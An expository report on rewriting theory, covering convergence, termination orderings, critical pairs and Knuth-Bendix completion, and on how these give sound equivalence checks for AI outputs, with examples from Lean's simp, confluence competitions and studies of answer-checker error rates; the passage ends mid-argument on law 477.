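# Confluence and normal forms for deciding when AI outputs are equivalent

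## Rewrite rules, normal forms and deciding sameness

Rewriting theory, a branch of logic and computer science, studies how expressions change step by step under fixed rules, each of which replaces one pattern with another. Simplifying (3 + 5) × 2 to 8 × 2 and then to 16 is an example. An old use of the theory is to decide whether two expressions that look different are equal by simplifying both as far as the rules allow and comparing the results. For some sets of rules this test is exact, meaning that the results match if and only if the equality of the two expressions follows from the rules.

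People and programs that grade, filter or approve the work of AI systems often have to decide whether a difference between two texts matters. An overseer may need to compare a model's answer with an answer key, or an old program with a model's faster version of it. Several models may have translated the same law into formal logic, as in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which examines such translations to find where they disagree. A planning system may propose the steps of an approved job in a new order.

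Comparing outputs as text takes little compute but is often wrong, even after some cleanup. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) grades answers to a set of competition problems by cleaning up the typesetting code and then comparing strings. This method recognizes three ways of typing the fraction ½ as the same answer, but treats 0.5 as a different one.

The overseer could ask a language model instead. Strong models are good at this, but a verdict without a proof doesn't reveal errors in the reasoning behind it. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five current models 200 pairs of equivalent programs. Arguing in free form, every model reached the right verdict on at least 66% of the tasks. When the models had to write their arguments in a format that a program could check, the share of proofs that passed without feedback ranged from 36%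 for the weakest model to 94% for the strongest. In one example, Opus 5.5 correctly judged that a loop that draws a row of the Mandelbrot set was equivalent to an optimized version, but it relied partly on the false claim that the variables x and y agree in both programs at the start of every pass. In a run that the researchers reconstructed by hand, x and y were (0, 0) in the original program at the second pass and (5, 0) in the optimized one.

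### Terms, rules and steps

A term is an expression built from symbols and variables. Kfoury (2026), in *String Rewriting Systems*, gives the usual definition, in which every variable and constant is a term, and so is a function symbol applied to the right number of terms. We can picture a term as a tree. For example, s(0) + 0 has the plus sign at its root, s(0) on the left branch and 0 on the right.

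Here s stands for "successor", or one more than, so that 0, s(0) and s(s(0)) are the numerals for zero, one and two. A rewrite rule is an equation used in one direction only. Two of them are enough for addition:

0 + y → y

s(x) + y → s(x + y)

The letters x and y are variables, and any term may take their place. A rewriting step finds a part of an expression that fits the left side of a rule and puts the matching right side there instead. Middeldorp (2026), in *Term Rewriting*, a textbook, uses these same two rules to work out one plus one:

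s(0) + s(0) → s(0 + s(0)) → s(s(0))

The first step uses the second rule, with 0 for x and s(0) for y. The second step applies the first rule to 0 + s(0), inside the outer s. No plus sign remains, so neither rule applies. An expression is a normal form when no rule applies to it, and s(s(0)) is the normal form of s(0) + s(0).

Two expressions are equal by the equations if a chain of steps connects them, where each step may run forwards or backwards. The terms s(0) + s(0) and 0 + s(s(0)) are equal because both rewrite to s(s(0)), so a chain can run forwards from the first term to s(s(0)) and then backwards to the second. The word problem is to decide whether such a chain exists. Searching for the chain directly is generally a bad method, since backward steps can make expressions longer, and a chain between two short expressions may have to pass through much longer ones.

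### Termination and confluence

Termination means that no expression allows an endless series of steps. We can prove it for the addition rules by counting the plus signs in an expression, then adding one for every pair made up of a plus sign and an s somewhere in its left argument. Every step, by either rule, lowers this total by exactly one. The total for s(0) + s(0) is two, and the calculation above took two steps. Kutsia's lecture slides, *Rewriting*, give u + v → v + u as an example of a rule that breaks termination. Its result always fits its own left side, so a program that applies it will swap the two arguments forever.

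A set of rewrite rules is confluent if any two expressions reached from the same starting expression can be rewritten into a common expression. For example, (0 + 0) + (0 + s(0)) can be rewritten on the left first, giving 0 + (0 + s(0)), or on the right first, giving (0 + 0) + s(0). One more step turns either result into 0 + s(0).

Kfoury gives a small system that terminates but is not confluent. It rewrites strings of letters, which are simple terms in which each letter is a function whose one argument is the rest of the string. The rules are ab → c and bc → d. Starting from abc, the first rule gives cc and the second gives ad. No rule applies to either result, so they cannot be rewritten to a common string. The rules terminate because each step shortens the string. In contrast, the rules ab → ba and ba → ab are confluent, since any step can be undone, but they do not terminate.

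Rules that are both terminating and confluent are called convergent. (Middeldorp and Kfoury call them "complete.") The addition rules are convergent.

### The decision theorem

The rest of the report depends on one theorem. If the rules are convergent, two expressions t and u are equal under the equations exactly when their normal forms are identical, symbol for symbol.

1. Every expression has exactly one normal form. Apply rules to t in any order. Termination means that this comes to an end, and it can only end at a normal form, so t has at least one. Now suppose t reaches two normal forms, n and m. By confluence there is an expression to which both n and m rewrite. But no rule applies to n or to m, so the only expression either can reach is itself. Therefore n and m are the same.

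2. Identical normal forms imply equality. Suppose t and u both rewrite to n. Follow the steps from t to n, and then the steps from u to n in reverse. That is a chain from t to u.

3. Equality implies identical normal forms. Suppose a chain runs from t to u, and look at any two neighbours in it. One of them, call it p, rewrites to the other, q, in a single step. Whatever normal form q reaches, p reaches too, by taking that step first. Since p has only one normal form, p and q share it. The same holds at every link, so the normal form never changes along the chain, and t and u have the same one.

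The third step matters most because it implies that if two terms have different normal forms, no chain connects them, however long. The addition rules reduce s(0) + s(0) to s(s(0)) and s(0) + 0 to s(0). These normal forms differ, so two short calculations rule out infinitely many possible chains between the two sums.

Notes from RWTH Aachen turn the theorem into a two-step algorithm. It reduces both terms for as long as possible, applying the rules in any order, then returns "true" if the results are the same and "false" otherwise. The program doesn't need a strategy for choosing which rule to try first, and two people who write it differently will get the same verdicts.

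The theorem holds under a slightly weaker condition than termination. Kutsia also proves it for confluent rules under which every expression has a normal form, even if some paths never end. For example, under the rules a → b, b → a, a → c and b → c, the only normal form is c, but a program can alternate between a and b forever. With such rules, a program has to explore the possible paths side by side, whereas with terminating rules it can follow any single path to the end.

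### What fails without each property

If the rules terminate but are not confluent, identical normal forms still prove equality, because step 2 of the proof does not use confluence. Step 3 does require it, so different normal forms no longer prove inequality.

Kutsia's example comes from group theory. A group has an operation ∘, a neutral element e and an inverse i(x) for every x, and three equations define it. Reading them from left to right gives the rules (x ∘ y) ∘ z → x ∘ (y ∘ z), e ∘ x → x and i(x) ∘ x → e. The equations imply that x ∘ i(x) equals e. Kutsia writes out a nine-step proof, which starts by replacing e with i(x ∘ i(x)) ∘ (x ∘ i(x)). But no rule applies to either e or x ∘ i(x), so they are two different normal forms, and a program that treated different normal forms as proof of inequality would wrongly report that the expressions are unequal. Completion, which the next section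 describes, can repair this set by adding the missing rules.

A checker without confluence can even fail to match an output with itself. Under the rules ab → c and bc → d, abc becomes cc if the checker starts from the left and ad if it starts from the right. Computing every normal form of each side would fix this, and is feasible in principle because, as Kfoury shows for strings, a finite set of terminating rules can reach only finitely many results from any starting string. It would not help the checker match e with x ∘ i(x), because each has only one normal form and the two differ.

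If the rules are confluent but do not terminate, the first half of Step 1 fails, because an expression may have no normal form and the program may never return. Any answer it does return is still sound. If two equal expressions both reach normal forms, confluence guarantees that these are identical, so a mismatch proves that the expressions differ. With the rules ab → ba and ba → ab, a program could detect the loop. Other rules keep producing new expressions, and then a program searching for a meeting point can never stop and conclude that none exists. Kutsia notes that, without termination, it is undecidable in general whether two expressions have a common successor.

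### Where the ideas came from

Alonzo Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved the first famous confluence theorem in 1936. They showed that in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, results reached by different orders of evaluation can always be reconciled. M. H. A. Newman generalized the idea beyond any particular notation in *On theories with a combinatorial definition of 'equivalence'* (1942). His result, now called Newman's Lemma, makes confluence much easier to prove because, if rules terminate, one only has to check that the results of any two single steps from the same start can meet again. *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of the proof. Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix made the lemma practical in *Simple Word Problems in Universal Algebras* (1970). *Rewrite Systems*, a handbook survey by Nachum Dershowitz and Jean-Pierre Jouannaud,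 credits Knuth with an effective test of whether terminating rules always give unique results, based on the places where rules overlap (critical pairs). Knuth and Bendix also showed how to derive convergent rules from a set of equations, although the University of Texas at Austin's *Knuth-Bendix Algorithm* notes that the method has no solution for some rather simple systems.

### Three verdicts and two kinds of error

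A checker should be able to return "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unknown". With convergent rules and enough time and memory, it needs only the first two. If nobody has proved the rules confluent, matching normal forms still justify "equivalent", but different normal forms justify only "unknown". If the rules may not terminate, the checker needs a limit on the number of steps and should return "unknown" when it reaches that limit. It should also return "unknown" when it cannot translate an output into a term.

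A false acceptance means accepting outputs as equivalent when they are not, and a false rejection means refusing to accept outputs that are equivalent. The decision theorem rules out both, but only for equality under the chosen equations. Errors can still occur if the equations do not capture what the outputs mean or if the outputs are translated into terms incorrectly.

Many checkers can return only two verdicts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method in AI training, in which a program compares a model's answer with a reference and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. An answer that the program fails to recognize gets the same 0 as a wrong answer. The researchers collected about 226,000 answers that one widely used checker had marked wrong and had two language models recheck them. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers (38.5%) to be correct. A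 hand check of 200 of these found one mistake, so the figure is probably close to the truth, at least for this checker and these problems.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by three such checkers, which compare mathematical answers using handwritten rules. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. They have trouble matching pairs such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. The 14% can't be compared directly with the 38.5% from Xu and colleagues, because it is a share of all correct answers and theirs is a share of all rejected answers.

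This lopsided pattern is expected from rules that are sound but incomplete, since a match is strong evidence of equivalence while a mismatch often means only that a rule was missing. Language models used as judges tend to err differently. For the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) likewise found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct. But a model can also lean towards rejection. In *SCRBench* (2026), which asks whether a modified program still behaves like the original, the small and now dated GPT-4.1-nano mostly answered "no", so it recognized 99.33% of the pairs that differed but only 11.64% of those that were equivalent. A single accuracy figure hides this kind of bias, so evaluations of a checker should report false acceptances and false rejections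 as separate rates.

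## Writing rules that stop and agree

An author who wants convergent rules can check that every rule is true, prove that the rules terminate, then test whether they are confluent and add the missing rules if they are not. The order matters because the usual test for confluence depends on termination.

### Step 1: Check that every rule is true

A rule is sound if its two sides are equal for every value that its variables can take. A single exception can make a checker accept a wrong answer. For example, the rule √(x²) → x holds for zero and positive numbers, but when x is −1, it turns √((−1)²) into −1. Squaring first gives √1, which is 1, so the rule makes 1 equal to −1. Adding 1 to both sides gives 2 = 0, halving gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number n gives n = 0, so all numbers become equal. A program that only simplifies may never carry out all these steps, but the repair procedure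 in Step 4 searches for such consequences and turns them into rules.

Whether a rule is true also depends on what the outputs mean. The rule (x + y) − y → x is sound for whole numbers but not for the floating-point numbers in most programs, which keep only about 16 significant digits. In floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ evaluates to 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding in the first addition. A checker that used this rule on programs could approve a rewrite that changes their results.

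A language model can propose rules much faster than a person can, but testing them on examples is not enough to show that they are correct. The rule √(x²) → x is wrong for negative x, but it passes if all the test values are positive. Each proposed rule needs a proof that covers all values, and a program should check that proof.

Lean is a proof assistant, a formal language whose small core program checks every proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Simp Normal Forms* explains that Lean's simplifier, simp, gets its rules from theorems and procedures that users have marked for that purpose. A model could propose any theorem, and Lean would reject a false one because it would have no proof.

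Two gaps remain. The first is that Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof and only gives a warning. In a discussion started by Voss (2025), *Is `simp` still an ordered rewriting system in Lean 4?*, another user, Henrik Böving, used "sorry" to make two working simp rules from unproved equations. Anyone who takes rules from a model has to reject such placeholders. The second is that a proof concerns Lean's definitions, which may not be the intended ones. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so x/0 → 0 is a provable rule there, but a teacher would not want it in a program that marks homework.

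### Step 2: Prove that the rules terminate

The usual way to prove termination is to rank terms so that every rewriting step leads to a lower one. A reduction ordering is a ranking with three properties:

- No sequence of terms goes down forever.
- If s ranks above t, it still does when both stand in the same place inside a larger expression.
- If s ranks above t, it still does when we replace the variables in both by the same terms.

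Because of the last two properties, we only need to compare the two sides of each rule. If every left side ranks above its right side, every rewrite step produces a lower-ranked term, wherever the step happens and whatever the variables stand for. Every terminating set of rules has a suitable ordering, since we can rank s above t whenever s rewrites to t in one or more steps. The difficulty is finding one that we can check.

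Numbers often work. Consider the rule for multiplying out brackets:

x × (y + z) → (x × y) + (x × z)

It makes expressions longer, so counting symbols won't prove termination. Instead, give each variable a whole number of at least 2. If the two arguments of a plus sign have the values a and b, give the sum the value a + b + 1. Give a product the value ab. With a, b and c for x, y and z, the two sides come to:

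left: a(b + c + 1) = ab + ac + a

right: ab + ac + 1

The left side is larger by a − 1, which is at least 1 because a is at least 2. If all three variables are 2, the step lowers the value from 10 to 9. The value also falls when the step is applied inside a larger expression, because both formulas grow when either argument grows. Every step therefore lowers a whole number that cannot drop below 2, so the process must end. The starting value also limits the number of steps. The expression x × (y + (z + w)) has the value 16 when every variable is 2, so it allows at most 14 steps. It takes only two, which lower the value to 15 and then 14.

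To get these values, we have to interpret the symbols so that the left side of each rule is always larger than the right. The ordinary meanings of + and × don't work because they give both sides of a true rule the same value, so applying the rule would not lower the value.

Path orderings avoid the search for formulas. The author ranks the symbols, and the ranking of terms follows from that. In a lexicographic path ordering, s ranks above t in any of these cases:

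- An argument of s is equal to t or ranks above it.
- The top symbol of s ranks above the top symbol of t, and s ranks above every argument of t.
- The top symbols are the same, s has the higher-ranking term at the first argument where they differ, and s ranks above every argument of t.

Suppose × ranks above +. Then x × (y + z) ranks above (x × y) + (x × z) if it ranks above both x × y and x × z, which it does because y + z ranks above its arguments y and z. A program can make such comparisons quickly and try many rankings of the symbols. The Knuth–Bendix ordering, another popular choice, gives each symbol a weight, compares total weights first and breaks ties with a ranking of the symbols.

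No reduction ordering can rank the left side of x + y → y + x above the right. If it did, swapping x and y would also rank y + x above x + y, and the two terms would form an infinite descending sequence, which a reduction ordering doesn't allow. Reversing the rule doesn't help, because it gives the same rule with the variables renamed. Rules for commutative operations need another method, such as ordered rewriting, which applies the equation only where it makes the given expression smaller.

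### Step 3: Test for confluence

Confluence is a claim about every expression and every path from it, so we cannot test it case by case. Two theorems reduce the work to a finite list of checks.

By Newman's Lemma, terminating rules are confluent if they are locally confluent, meaning that the results of any two single steps from the same expression can be rewritten to a common expression. *Coherence via Well-Foundedness* (2020) uses Gérard Huet's short proof of the lemma.

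1. Suppose u rewrites to v along one path and to w along another. If either path has no steps, the end of the other path is already a meeting point.

2. Otherwise, let v₁ and w₁ be the expressions after the first step on each path. By local confluence, both rewrite to some t.

3. Assume that the lemma already holds for v₁ and w₁. Since v₁ reaches both v and t, there is some p that v and t both reach.

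4. Now w₁ reaches w, and it also reaches p by way of t. So there is some q that w and p both reach. Since v reaches p, both v and w reach q.

The proof uses termination to justify the assumption in item 3. If the lemma failed for u, it would also fail for v₁ or w₁, then for some expression one step further on, and so on without end, which termination rules out.

The lemma is false without termination. Take the rules a → b, b → a, a → c and b → d. A single step from a leads to b or c, and b can still reach c through a. A single step from b leads to a or d, and a can still reach d through b. The rules are therefore locally confluent. But a reaches both c and d, which can never meet because no rule applies to either. The proof fails because the claim for a depends on the claim for b, which depends on the claim for a.

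We still have to test local confluence, and there are infinitely many expressions to start from, but most of them cause no disagreement. If two steps change separate parts of an expression, we can do them in either order and get the same result. If one step happens inside a part that the other rule only copies, we can also rewrite the two results to the same expression. For example, if we multiply out (0 + 0) × (y + z) before simplifying 0 + 0, we have two copies of 0 + 0 to simplify instead of one, but the result is the same.

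Two rules can conflict only where they match some of the same symbols. To find these places, we rename the variables so that the rules share none. We then look for a part of one left side, other than a bare variable, that becomes identical to the other left side when we fill in the variables no more than necessary. This gives the smallest expression on which the two rules overlap. Applying each rule to it gives two results, called a critical pair. For example, the rules ab → c and bc → d overlap on abc, and their critical pair is cc and ad. A rule can also overlap with itself, as aba → bab does on ababa.

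The other theorem, the critical pair lemma, states that rules are locally confluent exactly when the two members of every critical pair can be rewritten to a common expression. *Coherence via Well-Foundedness* gives a simple example whose only rule deletes adjacent x and x⁻¹ from a list. Each step shortens the list, so the rule terminates. Two deletions can overlap only on a stretch such as x, x⁻¹, x, and either one leaves x. The rule is therefore confluent.

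A program can always decide whether a finite set of terminating rules is confluent. Such a set has finitely many critical pairs, so the program can reduce both members of each pair to normal form and compare the results. If the results match for every pair, the rules are confluent. If they differ for any pair, some expression has two normal forms, and the rules are not confluent.

Conditions on rules make confluence harder to test. *Proving Confluence in the Confluence Framework with CONFident* (Gutiérrez, Lucas and Vítores, 2024) discusses the rules g(s(x)) → g(x) and f(g(x)) → x, where the second applies only if x rewrites to s(0). These rules can rewrite f(g(s(0))) to either s(0) or f(g(0)). No rule applies to s(0), and f(g(0)) can't go further because 0 does not rewrite to s(0), so the rules are not confluent. They become confluent if we forbid steps inside the arguments of a function,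 which prevents the step to f(g(0)).

Conditions can also remove overlaps. In the proceedings of the International Workshop on Confluence (2025), Schöpf and Middeldorp count two rules as overlapping only if some values satisfy both of their conditions. One of their examples has these rules for whole numbers:

f(x, y) → x + y, if x > 0

f(x, y) → d(x, y), if x = 2y and y > 0

f(x, y) → f(y, x), if x ≤ 0

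d(x, y) → y + x

No value of x is both above zero and at most zero, so the rule that swaps the arguments does not overlap with the other two rules for f. Those two do overlap, for instance on f(4, 2), but the results 4 + 2 and d(4, 2) both lead to 6. The swapping rule also creates an easily missed loop by turning f(0, 0) into itself, so the rules do not terminate and Newman's Lemma does not apply to them.

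### Step 4: Add the missing rules

When a critical pair ends in two different normal forms, the equations still make them equal, because both come from the expression where the rules overlap. Knuth-Bendix completion turns each such pair into a new rule, using the reduction ordering to choose a direction so that the larger set of rules still terminates. It then checks for overlaps with the new rule and removes any old rules that the new ones make unnecessary. It stops when the two members of every critical pair can be rewritten to the same expression.

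The classic example is the set of group equations from the previous section. Written with · for the operation and x⁻¹ for the inverse, the starting rules are:

e · x → x

x⁻¹ · x → e

(x · y) · z → x · (y · z)

We can use numbers again to choose the rules' directions. Variables take values of at least 2, and e has the value 2. If two terms have values a and b, the inverse of the first has the value a² and their product has the value 2ab + a. When every variable is 2, (x · y) · z has the value 50 and x · (y · z) has the value 42.

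The left side of the last rule contains x · y, which can take the form x⁻¹ · x. This gives the expression (x⁻¹ · x) · z. Moving the brackets turns it into x⁻¹ · (x · z). Cancelling first turns it into e · z and then z. No rule applies to x⁻¹ · (x · z) or to z, so completion adds a rule:

x⁻¹ · (x · z) → z

The table continues from there. Each row shows an overlap, its two results simplified with the rules found so far, and the new rule.

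| Overlap | One result | Other result | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · (x⁻¹ · (x · z)) | x · z | (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · z | (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · z → x · z (temporary) |
| (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · (x⁻¹ · x) | x | x · e | x · e → x |
| (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · e | x | (x⁻¹)⁻¹ | (x⁻¹)⁻¹ → x |
| e⁻¹ · e | e | e⁻¹ | e⁻¹ → e |
| (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · x⁻¹ | e | x · x⁻¹ | x · x⁻¹ → e |
| (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · (x⁻¹ · z) | z | x · (x⁻¹ · z) | x · (x⁻¹ · z) → z |
| (x · y) · (x · y)⁻¹ | e | x · (y · (x · y)⁻¹) | x · (y · (x · y)⁻¹) → e (temporary) |
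| x⁻¹ · (x · (y · (x · y)⁻¹)) | y · (x · y)⁻¹ | x⁻¹ | y · (x · y)⁻¹ → x⁻¹ (temporary) |
| y⁻¹ · (y · (x · y)⁻¹) | (x · y)⁻¹ | y⁻¹ · x⁻¹ | (x · y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹ · x⁻¹ |

The rules marked as temporary drop out, because later rules do their work. For example, once (x⁻¹)⁻¹ → x is available, it turns (x⁻¹)⁻¹ · z into x · z without help. Ten rules remain, and all their critical pairs meet:

- e · x → x
- x · e → x
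- x⁻¹ · x → e
- x · x⁻¹ → e
- (x · y) · z → x · (y · z)
- x⁻¹ · (x · z) → z
- x · (x⁻¹ · z) → z
- e⁻¹ → e
- (x⁻¹)⁻¹ → x
- (x · y)⁻¹ → y⁻¹ · x⁻¹

The set now includes x · x⁻¹ → e, the equation that took Kutsia nine steps to prove from the original three. To see the rules at work, compare (a · b)⁻¹ · (a · c) with (c⁻¹ · b)⁻¹, where a, b and c are constants:

(a · b)⁻¹ · (a · c) → (b⁻¹ · a⁻¹) · (a · c) → b⁻¹ · (a⁻¹ · (a · c)) → b⁻¹ · c

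(c⁻¹ · b)⁻¹ → b⁻¹ · (c⁻¹)⁻¹ → b⁻¹ · c

The normal forms match, so the two expressions are equal in every group. Suppose a student or a model makes the common mistake of simplifying (a · b)⁻¹ to a⁻¹ · b⁻¹. The rules reduce (a · b)⁻¹ to b⁻¹ · a⁻¹, and no rule applies to a⁻¹ · b⁻¹. The normal forms differ, so the simplification does not follow from the group equations.

### Three ways for completion to end

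Completion succeeds on the group example, but it can fail when it reaches an equation it cannot orient. If we add x · y = y · x to the group equations, the basic procedure fails immediately because no reduction ordering ranks either side above the other.

Completion can also run forever. One example uses strings of the letters a and b with the single equation aba = bab. If longer strings rank above shorter ones, and strings of the same length follow dictionary order with a above b, the equation becomes the rule aba → bab. This rule overlaps with itself on ababa. Applying it at the two possible positions gives babba and abbab, so completion adds abbab → babba. The new rule overlaps with aba → bab on abbaba and leads to abbbab → babbaa, which in turn leads to abbbbab → babbaaa. Each new rule produces another with one more b in the middle of its left side.

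Completion can run forever even when the word problem is decidable. For example, applying the equation aba = bab never changes the length of a string, so each string is equal to only finitely many others, and a program can list them all. Whether completion stops can also depend on the choice of ordering, and some completion programs try several.

An interrupted run is still useful. All the rules it has produced follow from the original equations, so any match a checker finds with them is reliable.

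### Confluence provers and their certificates

Authors don't have to do this work by hand, because programs can search for termination proofs, compute critical pairs and try many other criteria for confluence. But confluence is undecidable for term rewriting in general, as Gutiérrez and colleagues point out, so these programs can't settle every case and may have to return "maybe". Some restricted cases are easy even without termination. For rules with no variables, *Deciding Confluence and Normal Form Properties of Ground Term Rewrite Systems Efficiently* (Felgenhauer, 2017) gives a method whose running time grows at most with the cube of the total size of the rules.

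The tools compete every year, and *15th Confluence Competition* (Middeldorp, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each category has 100 problems, mostly drawn at random from a database of 1,628, and participants can submit secret ones. A tool answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" and then gives a proof. If one tool answers "yes" and another "no", one of them must be wrong, and the organizers remove tools with wrong answers from the results. In 2024 they disqualified ACP, a frequent winner, from a category on unique normal forms.

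At the Confluence Competition (2025), in Leipzig, the tool CSI took first place for ordinary term rewriting and for reliability. It won the term rewriting category again at the Confluence Competition (2026), in Lisbon, as it has every year since 2020. AProVE, which is mainly a termination prover but also analyses Java and C programs, took third prize in that category in 2026. One of its methods is the test from Step 3, which combines a termination proof with a local confluence check. Termination provers also have their own contest, the Termination and Complexity Competition.

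Many of the tools' other methods work without termination. Middeldorp and colleagues give an example from the tool Hakusan, about a small language of functions with the rules Sxyz → xz(yz), Kxy → x, Ix → x and SKK → I. These rules allow endless computations, so Newman's Lemma doesn't apply. The expression SKKx rewrites either to Ix or to Kx(Kx), and both lead to x. Hakusan uses this to show that the full set is confluent if the rules for K and I alone are. It then removes those rules as well, which leaves nothing to prove. *Decreasing Diagrams are Complete for Confluence* (2026) is about decreasing diagrams, another method that doesn't need termination.

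A prover is a large program and may contain bugs, so several tools can produce a certificate, which is a proof in a fixed format that a separate program checks. The best-known checker is CeTA, which its developers have proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It won the certification category each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 its developers added support for a criterion due to Okui. Existing tools covered this criterion only in part, so the developers also wrote CeTA-Prover to produce the proofs. CeTA-Prover uses unverified code to search for rewriting steps, which is safe because CeTA checks the finished proof. The same approach suits rules from a language model, which can use any search method as long as a trusted program checks the result.

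Rule sets also grow, and rechecking everything after each change is wasteful. Lambdapi is a proof assistant whose users can add their own rewrite rules. Its *Module Tool.Lcr* checks local confluence incrementally, so when a user adds rules, it only needs to examine the critical pairs that involve them.

### Confluence in Lean's library

Lean's simp is a good practical test of these ideas because its thousands of rules come from many authors. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) counted over 7,000 of these rules in mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and described automatic checks on them. One check looks for redundant rules, such as those whose left sides other rules would rewrite first. Its first version found more than a hundred problems. Another check keeps commutativity rules out of the default set.

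These checks prove neither termination nor confluence. In the discussion that Voss started, Böving's two unproved rules were f(x) → g(x) and g(x) → f(x). Lean accepted both, and simp alternated between them until it reached its recursion limit. Simp compares the size of terms only for rules that merely rearrange their variables. The Lean Language Reference states that simp does not guarantee confluence, so the result can depend on the order in which simp applies the rules. It still recommends that authors aim for confluence, because this makes a library more predictable and tends to expose missing or badly chosen rules.

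The order in which rules are tried matters in practice. In *simp proofs depend on order in which lemmas are tried*, Breitner (2024) changed simp to try specific rules before general ones. This broke a fair number of proofs, including some that used only a hand-picked list of rules.

Some user-reported failures are critical pairs in the sense of Step 3. *nonconfluent simp `Fin.succ_zero_eq_one`* (Gerbscheid, 2024) describes a failure involving a function defined by cases, with one value for zero and another for the successor of a number. One rule evaluates the function when its argument has the form "successor of n". Another rewrites "successor of 0" as 1. Simp applied the second rule first, so the evaluation rule no longer matched. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, agreed that the fix was probably to add copies of the evaluation rule for particular numbers such as 1. Completion would derive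 the copy for 1 from the overlap between the two rules.

Weiyi Wang (2025), in *simp doesn't work until I remove certain theorem*, found a similar case. One rule rewrites the product of t copies of s/t as (s/t)ᵗ. Another splits the product into a numerator and a denominator, which leads to sᵗ/tᵗ. The rules lack the equation (s/t)ᵗ = sᵗ/tᵗ, which would connect the two results, but Wang could not tell which side was simpler. A reduction ordering would settle the direction, though perhaps not the most convenient one for people writing proofs.

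Lean's developers have a program that searches the simp rules for critical pairs. In December 2024 Morrison said it was not yet in the main version of Lean because problems were accumulating faster than Morrison could fix them. By April 2025 Morrison had used it heavily to improve the rules for basic types, according to Joachim Breitner in the discussion of Wang's example. In the same discussion the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that confluence would keep a proof that simp can complete today from breaking when someone adds a rule tomorrow. Buzzard also asked Morrison whether simp should be confluent, and Morrison replied that this was asking too much in practice.

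## What a verdict proves and what no checker can decide

When convergent rules reduce two outputs to different normal forms, no chain of rewrite steps connects the outputs. They may still agree in every case anyone cares about, because "equivalent" has several meanings and a verdict usually concerns only one.

### Three kinds of equality

Two expressions are equal by the given equations if a chain of steps connects them. They are equal value by value if they give the same result whichever concrete values replace the variables. Two programs are equal in behaviour if nobody who runs them can observe a difference.

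Two expressions can have the same value for all numerals even when the equations do not imply that they are equal. The addition rules 0 + y → y and s(x) + y → s(x + y) give an example. Both rules need a left argument that is 0 or starts with s. In x + y and y + x the left argument is a variable, so neither rule applies and both expressions are normal forms. Because the rules are convergent and the normal forms differ, the equations do not imply x + y = y + x, even though any two numerals have the same sum in either order.

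Both facts can hold because the two equations are also true of structures other than the whole numbers. One such structure adds two objects, p and q, to the numbers, with s(p) = p and s(q) = q. In it, p + y = p and q + y = q for every y, and n + p = p and n + q = q for every number n. Both addition equations still hold. For example, s(p) + y and s(p + y) are both p. But p + q = p and q + p = q. A chain of steps preserves equality in every structure that satisfies the equations, so no chain can lead from x + y to y + x.

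The usual proof that the order of addition doesn't matter uses induction, which proves a claim for 0 and then proves that whenever it holds for a number, it holds for the next. Counting up from 0 never reaches p or q, so induction doesn't cover them.

The addition rules reduce every sum without variables to a numeral, so if two such sums have different normal forms, they have different values. A mismatch between them is therefore stronger evidence of an error than a mismatch between two formulas that contain variables.

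Whether two programs behave alike depends on what users can observe. Suppose one program stores the set {1, 2} as the list [1, 2] and another stores it as [2, 1]. The lists are different values, but if users can only ask whether a number is in the set, the programs behave alike. Two functions that always return the same number behave differently if one also deletes a file.

### What different normal forms prove

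Garrett Birkhoff proved that a chain of steps connects two expressions exactly when they are equal in every structure that satisfies the equations. So if convergent rules give two expressions different normal forms, there is a countermodel, which is a structure that satisfies the equations but in which the two expressions differ. *Rózsa* (2026) explains that checking a countermodel requires showing that the given equations hold for all values, but only one set of values for which the two expressions differ.

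The Equational Theories Project used this on a large scale to study magmas, which are sets with one operation ⋄ that takes two inputs and need not obey any familiar law. More than fifty contributors took the 4,694 simplest laws, those with at most four uses of ⋄, and asked for every ordered pair whether the first law implies the second (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025, *The Equational Theories Project*). By April 2025 they had settled all 22,028,942 questions with the help of Lean. About 37% of the implications are true.

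Law 477 is x = y ⋄ (x ⋄ (y ⋄ (y ⋄ y))). Used from right to left, it becomes a rule:

y ⋄ (x ⋄ (y ⋄ (y ⋄ y))) → x

The rule terminates because every step shortens the expression. Zheng (2024), in *Equation 477*, compared lengths to show that it is also confluent. If the rule overlapped with itself, one of the smaller products inside its left side would have to take the form b ⋄ (a ⋄ (b ⋄ (b ⋄ b))). The innermost product, y ⋄ y, can't take this form because its two halves are the same, so b would have to equal a ⋄ (b ⋄ (b ⋄ b)), which is longer than b. The other two products, y ⋄ (y ⋄ y) and x ⋄ (y ⋄ (y ⋄ y)), fail for similar reasons. The rule therefore has no overlaps, and so no critical pairs to check.

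Law 477 does not imply law 1426, which is x = (x ⋄ x) ⋄ (x ⋄ (x ⋄ x)), because the rule doesn't apply anywhere on either side of law 1426, so the two sides are different normal forms. The normal forms themselves make up the countermodel. Its operation, described in Equational Theories' *Some abstract nonsense*, joins two normal forms with ⋄ and then simplifies the result. The day after Zheng posted the argument, Joachim Breitner had a Lean proof that refuted this implication and five others from law 477.

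Tests on small examples would have pointed the wrong way. Suppose a finite magma satisfies law 477. By the law, every x is y ⋄ something, so multiplying by y on the left reaches every element. In a finite set, this is possible only if no two elements give the same result, so we can cancel y on the left. Now put a for y and a ⋄ a for x in law 477:

a ⋄ a = a ⋄ ((a ⋄ a) ⋄ (a ⋄ (a ⋄ a)))

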